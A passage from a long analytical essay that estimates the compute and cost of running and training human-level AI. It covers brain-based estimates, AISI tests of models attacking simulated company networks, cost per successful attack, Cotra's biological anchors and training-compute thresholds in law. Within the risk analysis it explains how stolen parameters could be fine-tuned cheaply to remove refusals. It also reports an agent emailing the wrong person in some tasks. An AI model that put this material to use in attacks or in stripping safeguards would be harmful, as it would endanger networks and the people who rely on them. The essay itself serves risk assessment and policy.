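A person who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also collect ten gigabytes, which seems to Byrnes, if anything, too much. An RTX 4090 could hold that much and read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading it all that often, since most memories stay inactive until something triggers them.

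The estimate implies that the brain uses 10^14 synapses to store 10^11 bits, or 0.001 bits per synapse. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses calculate as well as store. A fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex must also learn to detect edges separately, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole picture.

A reader objected that step 1 assumes the answer, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model had all the capacity that human-level language requires. Another reader brought up Kim Peek, an American who was said to have memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. At 1 megabyte per book, that is 9 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks good compression could reduce this to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes.

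He kept his 75% estimate for a single gaming card, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on an RTX 4090 and would need four RTX 5090s. His conclusion now depends on the true figure being well below the limit, or on the PC keeping knowledge it isn't using in its main memory. Peek is also weak evidence about what science requires, because although he shows that a brain can store gigabytes of text, an AI scientist could look up a phone number on a disk.

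Cannell replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that the amount of stored knowledge is a poor guide to the size of the network that uses it. He bases his argument on the bandwidth problem described above. A single AI thinking on its own uses each weight once per fetch, so he allows 1 byte of bandwidth for each FLOP. A network of 10^14 synapses then needs 10^14 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

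A hundred cards would be too few, because they have only 2.4 terabytes of memory and 10^14 synapses take about 62 terabytes at the 5 bits per synapse that Cannell uses elsewhere. In the same discussion, a computer engineer who designs chips for running AI reached a similar figure, 68 terabytes. He estimated that it would take 960 NVIDIA A100s, costing $24 million, and called this easily affordable for an AI company.

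Byrnes answers that a program can store the same knowledge more compactly. Cannell thinks this saves memory only by increasing computation. In one of his examples, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but the computer has to use every parameter to work out a single point. A larger file organised like an index lets the computer go almost straight to the point it needs. Cannell believes the brain is like the larger file, with many synapses and little computation for each thought.

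If he is right, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact model does. Byrnes tested this by roughly comparing the cortex with GPT-3. He estimated that the language-related tenth of the cortex uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, ten times the 3 × 10^11 he estimated for one step of running and updating GPT-3. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the GPT-3 step, which is closer to what the 2-FLOP rule implies, and thought the cortex might need as little as 3 × 10^11. By his figures the two are about equal, given the uncertainty.

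So the comparison doesn't show that compact storage requires much extra computation, though it is very rough and treats a step of GPT-3 as equal to a human thought. Cannell adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much data, which he attributes to its larger network. Byrnes accepts that spare capacity helps with learning. He thinks of it as room to keep track of many unlikely ideas, most of which a finished model can discard.

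Kimi K3, at 1.6 terabytes, is far larger than Byrnes's limit and about one-fortieth the size of Cannell's network. The dispute hardly matters for a large AI company, because Cannell's 62-terabyte network would fit on about 220 Rubin GPUs. It does determine whether the criminal group has enough memory, because the group's cards could easily hold the AI that Byrnes describes but not Cannell's network.

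### What the comparison with a brain leaves out

The example model uses 1/250 of the estimated 10^15 FLOP/s of a human brain, but a second of its output may achieve much less than a second of human thought.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user doesn't see it. Kimi K3 always does this, according to Hugging Face. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, it uses 41 times as much computation as it would for the answer alone, and at 50 tokens per second the whole response takes about seven minutes. Longer jobs use far more tokens. In a comparison of coding agents that Mistral published with the release of Large 4, the average task took millions. By the 2-FLOP rule, Mistral Large 4 needs about 10^18 FLOP for 10 million tokens. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in about 17 minutes.

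Several copies of a model can also work together. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters and can split a job among 300 subagents, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. If each of them wrote 50 tokens per second, the group would need:

2 × 32 billion × 50 × 300 = 9.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is almost exactly the 10^15 estimate for the brain. The subagents would still need only one copy of the parameters, plus memory for each subagent's text.

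Some forecasters expect a much larger total. The median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI that matches humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appears. At 50 tokens per second, a single model using this much would have about 3 × 10^15 active parameters, nearly 30,000 times as many as Kimi K3. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters expected no important improvements in software, so that AI could match humans only through larger models.

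Byrnes sees a different gap between current AI and people, who are good at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks. He thinks this requires a model that keeps changing its parameters as it works. The parameters of Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 stay fixed while they run, and the models can only take notes or reread earlier text. Updating the parameters after every token would take two or three times as much arithmetic and considerably more memory. Byrnes expects the extra computing requirements to be small, because he thinks the brain learns only when something surprises it.

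The most important limit of this calculation is that it doesn't measure the computing needed for tasks the model can't do. Stanciuc reported that Kimi K3 scored 23% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on which Mistral Large 4 scored 41%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a computer network in which Kimi K3 completed every step in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, did so in six or seven.

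One success is enough to show that eight B300s can run an AI capable of that attack, at least against a simulated network, but not that they could run one that reliably breaks into a well-defended company. The closed models come closer to doing that, but developers don't publish these models' sizes, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

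## Working out what a dangerous task costs

FLOP/s figures show whether a machine can run a model. They don't show how long the model has to work on a harmful task or how often it fails. For an attacker who rents computing power, the practical limit is the total bill:

Cost of one success = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per success

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives figures for the first two terms. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, let each model use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a run of that length cost about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. If one run in four succeeded, a success would cost $340 on average.

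In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, roughly estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, the price of the three or four runs it took on average. A human expert who needed 14 hours would charge $1,750 to $2,625, so Bowley judged the human cheaper. But AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours, which at the same hourly rates would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model.

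A business usually needs a model to succeed every time, which costs more than a single success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports the cost of meeting that standard on a set of general tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 63 cents per run and $2.67 for each task it solved in all three trials. A single success would have cost at most 89 cents.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the tokens it used and doesn't affect the next attempt. On a real network, a failed attack may alert the defenders.

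### A simulated company network

The best evidence on the network test comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built, imitates the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

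In earlier tests, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find. It left none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could discover a way in by themselves. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
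| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so a success cost the same as an attempt, typically $168. It may still fail sometimes, but a model with a 75% success rate would have only a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Even at that rate, a success would cost $224. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of a human expert's time.

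Several conditions helped the models, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would.

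The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to break in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more.

The network test is harder than Zero Energy because it requires a defended network. At $168 per attempt, each success would cost an average of $16,800 if a security team stopped 99 of every 100 attacks. The criminal group's $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts, so price alone would probably stop the group only if fewer than one attempt in 6,000 succeeded. The group could spread its attempts over many companies so that one failure didn't ruin the rest.

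Getting access to the model would be harder than paying for it. OpenAI keeps the parameters private and offers a version with fewer restrictions only to approved security users, whom it monitors.

### From dollars to chips and energy

A rental price for chips converts the $168 into hardware and energy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023 that a very large customer could rent an H100 for $2.50 an hour. At that price:

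1. $168 ÷ $2.50 per hour = about 67 chip-hours
2. 67 chip-hours × 700 watts = about 47 kilowatt-hours
3. 47 kilowatt-hours ÷ 20 watts = about 2,350 hours, or roughly 100 days of a human brain's energy use

The lowest cloud price found was $4.76, which would roughly halve all three results. Cooling and other equipment could double the energy used.

Measured in FLOP, however, 67 chip-hours equal at most 67 hours of brain computation, or less than three days, because an H100 at its peak speed matches a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

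These conversions are rough because price is a poor guide to the hardware used. Developers may charge extra to recover training costs, or charge less to win customers. By AISI's figures, the 100-million-token run that cost $85 on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Differences in model size probably explain some of that 70-fold range, but nobody can tell from the prices how much.

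The price of the same work on the same model can also vary. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested how well agents write tasks for training other models. One agent's bill was more than four times what it should have been because a cache, which saves the results of processing text the model has already read, never switched on.

The price also depends on users sharing chips. Using 67 chip-hours over a 15.4-hour run works out to an average of between four and five H100s. But a person running the model alone would need enough memory for all its parameters, which for Kimi K3 means 32 H100s, however little work it does.

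### The argument that AI will cost too much

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most detailed case that AI will be too expensive to transform the economy by 2043. They require it to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human work. They estimate the cost from the brain:

1. They start from other researchers' estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.
2. They multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, citing the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell.
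3. They multiply by about 100 because a neuron has to work out whether to fire far more often than it fires.
4. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which would take 100,000 to 1 million H100s at 10^15 useful FLOP/s each.
5. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

Costs would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25, and further if the $25 also had to cover training and robots.

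Steps 2 and 3 account for almost all of the difference. Without them, the AI would need one to ten H100s and cost $2.50 to $25 an hour, even at 2023 prices. Both steps are doubtful. A smaller model of the same cell lowers the estimate based on Beniaguev and colleagues' network by a factor of about 1,000, and Carlsmith already counts firing decisions separately, at no more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't treat their brain estimate as a minimum. They give a 10% probability to each of ten levels of computation that an AI might need, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more. They then combine these with a forecast of how much computation a dollar will buy:

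| Improvement in computation per dollar | Probability | Most the AI can need, in FLOP/s | Probability that it needs no more | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 10^16 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 times | 40% | 10^17 | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 10^18 | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% | 10^19 | 40% | 0.8% |

The last column adds up to their 16% probability that AI will be cheap enough. The result is sensitive to the cost cutoff they chose. With a tenfold improvement, for example, an AI that needs 10^17 FLOP/s would cost exactly $25 an hour, which they count as too expensive. Counting such cases as cheap enough would raise the probability to about a quarter.

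They multiply the 16% by nine other probabilities, such as a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and a 70% chance that no war stops progress. This gives their final estimate of 0.4%. If AI were certain to be cheap enough, the estimate would still be only 2.5%, so most of their pessimism comes from the other steps.

### What AI agents cost in 2026

Researchers have measured what AI agents cost to use for many kinds of professional work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) covers 690 office tasks, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) covers 75 healthcare tasks, and *Buildrix* (2026) compares agents with engineers on eight tasks in building engineering.

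| Work | Agent | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Healthcare | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | $1.82 | $3.58 |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | $4.72 | $8.23 |
| Building engineering | average of all agents | 79% | $0.58 | $0.73 |

At $25 an hour, 36 cents pays for about 52 seconds of a person's time. The best agent of 2024 completed only 43% of the same office tasks.

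*Buildrix* has the most direct comparison with people. Engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each task, or $200 to $4,000 at $25 an hour. The agents took nine minutes on average and scored 78, while the engineers scored 84. Eight tasks are a small sample, though, and the engineers reported their own hours.

These prices leave out some of an employer's costs. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against treating the human hours a task takes as its economic value, and notes that two equally accurate agents may need different amounts of human checking. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) says a cheaper agent can raise the total bill if people have to redo more of its work. Claude Fable 5 did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of the office tasks. A criminal can often ignore such mistakes, which a hospital or a bank has to pay for.

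Ord is less optimistic about costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* In December 2025 he studied a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. He calculated each model's cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while OpenAI's o3 reached $350.

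Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising. He also suspected that the OpenAI figures were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. His method may also overstate the cost. It divides the most a model may spend on any one task by the length of a task that the model completes half the time, but that spending limit has to be high enough for much longer tasks.

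None of these studies tests whether AI can do nearly all valuable work, the standard Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set. The tasks are done on a computer, and the agents fail at many of them. But when agents succeed, they cost far less than $250,000 an hour, and often less than $25. This suggests that these tasks need much less computation than the brain estimate of 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Tasks that nobody has priced

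No one has measured what the scientist test would cost. If the research needs a laboratory, each attempt takes materials, equipment, staff and time as well as tokens. Suppose an AI can plan an experiment for $168, each experiment costs $10,000 and takes a week, and one in 20 works. A success would cost about $203,000 on average, with less than 2% of that going to computing. It would take about 20 weeks if the experiments ran one after another. Cheaper computing would hardly help unless it also led to better choices of experiment.

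Success is also harder to recognise in science. A hacker can usually tell whether they have entered a network, but a scientist may need several more experiments to find out whether a result is real.

The cost of sustained action against all of humanity is even harder to estimate. No test has measured a success rate, and people would react to a failed attempt. It might also take many AIs running for a long time. A million AIs at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $22 billion a year, but nobody knows whether that is far too many or far too few. At that scale, the supply of chips matters as well as their price. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, the supply of compute affects both which tasks AI can take over and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.

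### Paying for better results

Spending more on a task often improves the result, so compute may still limit the hardest tasks. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 solved five more of the healthcare tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but cost $218 more to run on the whole set. Each extra success therefore cost about $44, compared with an average of $3.58 per success for Sonnet.

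Spending more gets more of the work a model can already do, but is less effective at extending what the model can do. In *AutoDataBench*, Kimi K3's runs cost 3.4 times as much when it had more time and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so each task still cost about $12. Ord found that the length of task a model can complete eventually levels off as spending rises. At the point where he judges it to have levelled off, spending 10% more lengthens the task by only 1%. If that rate continued, doubling the length would take about 1,000 times as much money.

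A task that needed 1,000 times as much computing as a typical successful run on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which the criminal group could afford. One that needed a million times as much would cost $168 million. The group couldn't pay that, but Colossus 2 could supply the 67 million chip-hours in about two days.

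## Separating the cost of training from the cost of running

Most of the huge numbers in news about AI, such as 10^26 FLOP for a new model, are totals for training. The developer does this computation once, and nobody has to repeat it to use the model.

Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on training a model with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K3 has. One copy writing 50 tokens per second needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, so:

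10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^13 FLOP/s = 10^13 seconds, or about 320,000 years

One copy would have to write continuously for 320,000 years to use as much compute as its training did. A company with millions of customers may well use more compute running its models than training them, but the amount used for running depends on how many customers it has. So the compute used for training can't serve as R.

### A human lifetime as a training run

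A brain estimate also gives a figure for training, because people spend years learning before they can do skilled work. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) of brain activity comes to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives an upper bound for most of the company's recent models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^26 FLOP is about 100 human lifetimes of brain computation. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, or a tenth of a lifetime.

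The word "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discussed the figure on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thought Anthropic's largest models might have used more. He guessed that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,500 lifetimes.

If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Anthropic's models have had far more training compute than a scientist's brain uses in a lifetime, yet they still fail at things people learn to do. So current methods must get less out of each FLOP than the brain does, at least for those skills. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, an amount developers have only just reached in training. Like the brain estimate, the lifetime figure is an upper bound that assumes the right software. It also leaves out whatever evolution built into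 the newborn brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used such comparisons to try to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She defined this as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, using several quantities from biology, or "anchors", as guides. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's study.

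| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much as a brain does from birth to age 32 | about 10^24, before allowing for less efficient methods | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | The model runs on about as much compute as a brain and learns as artificial networks do | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10^33 | 10% |
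| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | about 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covered the chance that all of these were too low.

The evolution figure is the easiest to reproduce. About 10^21 animals, nearly all of them tiny worms called nematodes, each do about 10^4 FLOP/s, and this has gone on for about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the three gives 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 for this anchor, which is 10,000 times too high.

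The neural-network anchors carried the most weight, and they take more steps:

1. The brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra allowed ten times as much, 10^16, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated.
2. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters, a network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses by her count, and about 100 times as many as Kimi K3 has in total.
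3. A larger network needs more training examples.
4. Each example takes some amount of experience, which she called the effective horizon length. It is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped.

The formula is then:

Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Answering customers' phone calls has a short horizon, since a call lasts a few minutes and one token may be enough to show whether the model writes sensible English. Skills that natural selection shaped over generations might have a horizon of years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much compute, so this uncertainty accounts for most of the gap between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP/s, even 10^31 FLOP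 amounts to 10^15 seconds of experience, or 32 million years.

To estimate a date, she combined the anchors into one probability distribution for the compute needed in 2020. She then lowered the requirement each year to allow for better methods, and projected how much compute the largest project could afford as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year that amount reaches the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

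By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up the rest, and that short-horizon training might produce such an AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways that we can infer little about one from a quantity measured in the other. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected someone to find a new method, sooner than Cotra's dates, that would make the calculation irrelevant.

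One reply is that the anchors describe methods that would probably work if nobody thought of anything better, and were never meant as a literal prediction. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, called the report a "bounding exercise" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. On this reading, a better method would bring the date forward, as Yudkowsky also argues.

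Other critics questioned the inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noted that Cotra had estimated the gap between human and natural designs partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same gap 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the learning methods of 2020.

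In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that the structure of Cotra's forecast had held up but its date had not. Progress came mostly from scaling up existing methods, as she assumed, and no entirely new method has replaced them. But the training compute available, adjusted for better methods, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, mainly because the methods improved much faster. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 update of her model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a similar timeline. One of its forecasters expects that by mid-2028 a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

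Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the date, though not for the reason he stressed. His objection still applies to anyone who quotes an anchor as a minimum. Evolution was unplanned, and most of its 10^41 FLOP was computation by worms, so we can't infer from that figure that a developer needs anything close to it. All the anchors are also estimates for training, so even a correct one would leave R undecided.

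### Why brains seem so cheap to train

A human engineer's upbringing takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of work, but for AI *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Karnofsky's figure of "several hundred million". Karnofsky got it from assumptions based on Cotra's report:

1. Training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s.
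3. 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The compute that trained the AI could therefore run 300 million copies for a year, which he compared to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The 10^26-FLOP model at the start of this section has a ratio of only 320,000, because training it takes a ten-thousandth of the compute Karnofsky assumed and running each copy takes a tenth. That is still 16,000 times the human ratio. If training lasted 100 days, the same chips could then, by arithmetic alone, run about 1.2 million copies at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly expects that the hardware used to train the powerful AI he describes could run millions of copies of it.

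The reason the human ratio is so much lower is unsettled. Byrnes says little more than that algorithms differ, but there are two explanations that are more specific.

The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that people die too soon to be fully trained. A common rule of thumb for language models calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 16 million years to read at a normal speed of four words per second. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than its synapse count implies, and people's skills often level off well before they die.

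David Roodman's explanation, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, counts evolution as part of the training. Evolution tries out designs for brains, much as AI researchers try out designs for networks, and each lifetime is a single training run. The 20-to-1 ratio covers only the lifetime and takes the brain's design for granted. However, the usual figures for AI also leave out most of the researchers' failed experiments, so counting evolution narrows the gap only if it gave brains much more of a head start than researchers have given networks. Byrnes doubts that it did. He thinks a small team could find the important parts of the design by trial and error.

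The ratio also looks different per worker. Each engineer has to grow up separately, whereas developers can copy software freely, as Shulman notes in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. Training one engineer takes 10^24 FLOP by the lifetime estimate. A 10^26-FLOP training run spread over a million copies comes to 10^20 FLOP per copy, one ten-thousandth as much. A developer who expects to run that many copies has good reason to keep training long after a single worker would have stopped learning and started working.

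If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, even training might not need a large company. Training with 10^24 FLOP would take the criminal group's 500 gaming cards about 110 days at peak speed. At Byrnes' lower estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, 20 years of learning would take them a week. The cards' slow connections would add to these times. Nobody has published such a method, but no law of physics is known to rule it out.

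### When the parameters get out

For now, training a leading model from scratch is far beyond the group. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take its cards 30 years at peak speed. This barrier lasts only until someone releases, sells or steals a leading model's parameters. Kimi K3's files total 1,561 gigabytes and would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second.

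A thief can also change what the model does. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, for example to remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as much as running, so fine-tuning a model of Kimi K3's size on a billion tokens takes:

6 × 104 billion × 1 billion = about 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That would take the 500 cards less than two hours at peak speed. Updating every parameter would need more memory than the group has, but common methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

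Byrnes thinks the ratio of training compute to running compute matters little for policy. Even if only a few closely watched companies can train a human-level AI, he expects its parameters to reach the dark web eventually, and many people could then afford to fine-tune it.

### Training thresholds in law

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The times in the table assume peak speed.

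| Threshold, FLOP | Where it applies | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | On 500 gaming cards | On 40,000 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 1 | 110 days | under 2 hours |
| 10^25 | European Union's AI Act | 10 | 3 years | 17 hours |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 100 | 30 years | 7 days |

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

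Such thresholds work well for catching expensive training runs that start from scratch. Regulators can apply them before anyone knows what the model can do, and small developers are spared the paperwork. A criminal group with gaming graphics cards is unlikely to cross even the lower of the two legal thresholds, which a large company can cross in a day.

A training-compute threshold is more likely to miss models from developers who train efficiently. If most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, SB 53's threshold alone would not cover them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this problem, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. He said that relying on 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for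 large developers, even though McCandlish expects it to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its competitors.

Supporters of international limits worry about the same figure. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better training methods, assuming inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. The less compute a frontier model takes to train, the smaller the clusters inspectors have to find. Nesov replied that the danger depends on which models matter. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. The 16 H100-equivalents that the treaty would let people keep without monitoring would need about 200 years to perform that much computation, but only two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

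Regulators could measure the model instead of the compute used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A more efficient training method would lower this loss even if the compute stayed the same. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

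Most fine-tuning also falls below regulatory compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10^26-FLOP model, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times as much as the billion-token example needs.

Running a model doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. The original developer may have duties under the AI Act or SB 53, but a group that downloads the parameters and runs them on its own cards adds nothing to the training total, whatever it uses the model for.

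## Finding out who has enough hardware

An RTX 5090 gaming card has about a fifth of the peak speed of one H100. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because the amount of hardware a person has can vary so widely, the premise that too little compute is available can be true for only some people.

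If the human brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the same as an H100, the second column also gives the number of human brains each owner could match.

| Who | H100-equivalents | Human brains at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A person with one RTX 5090 | 0.2 | 1/500 |
| The criminal group, with 500 cards | about 105 | 1 |
| Huawei's flagship data centre, at 7% of Colossus 2 | about 100,000 | 1,000 |
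| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million | 50,000 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 |

### One person with a gaming computer

The card's memory limits it to small models, so what one person can do depends on how good small models are. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models small enough to fit on an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

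| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including the first two | 6.3 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74%.

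Epoch AI set the size limit at about 40 billion parameters, the most the card can hold at 4 bits per parameter with room for 8,000 tokens of text. For models that reason at length and write about 20,000 tokens per answer, the same calculation gives a limit of about 25 billion.

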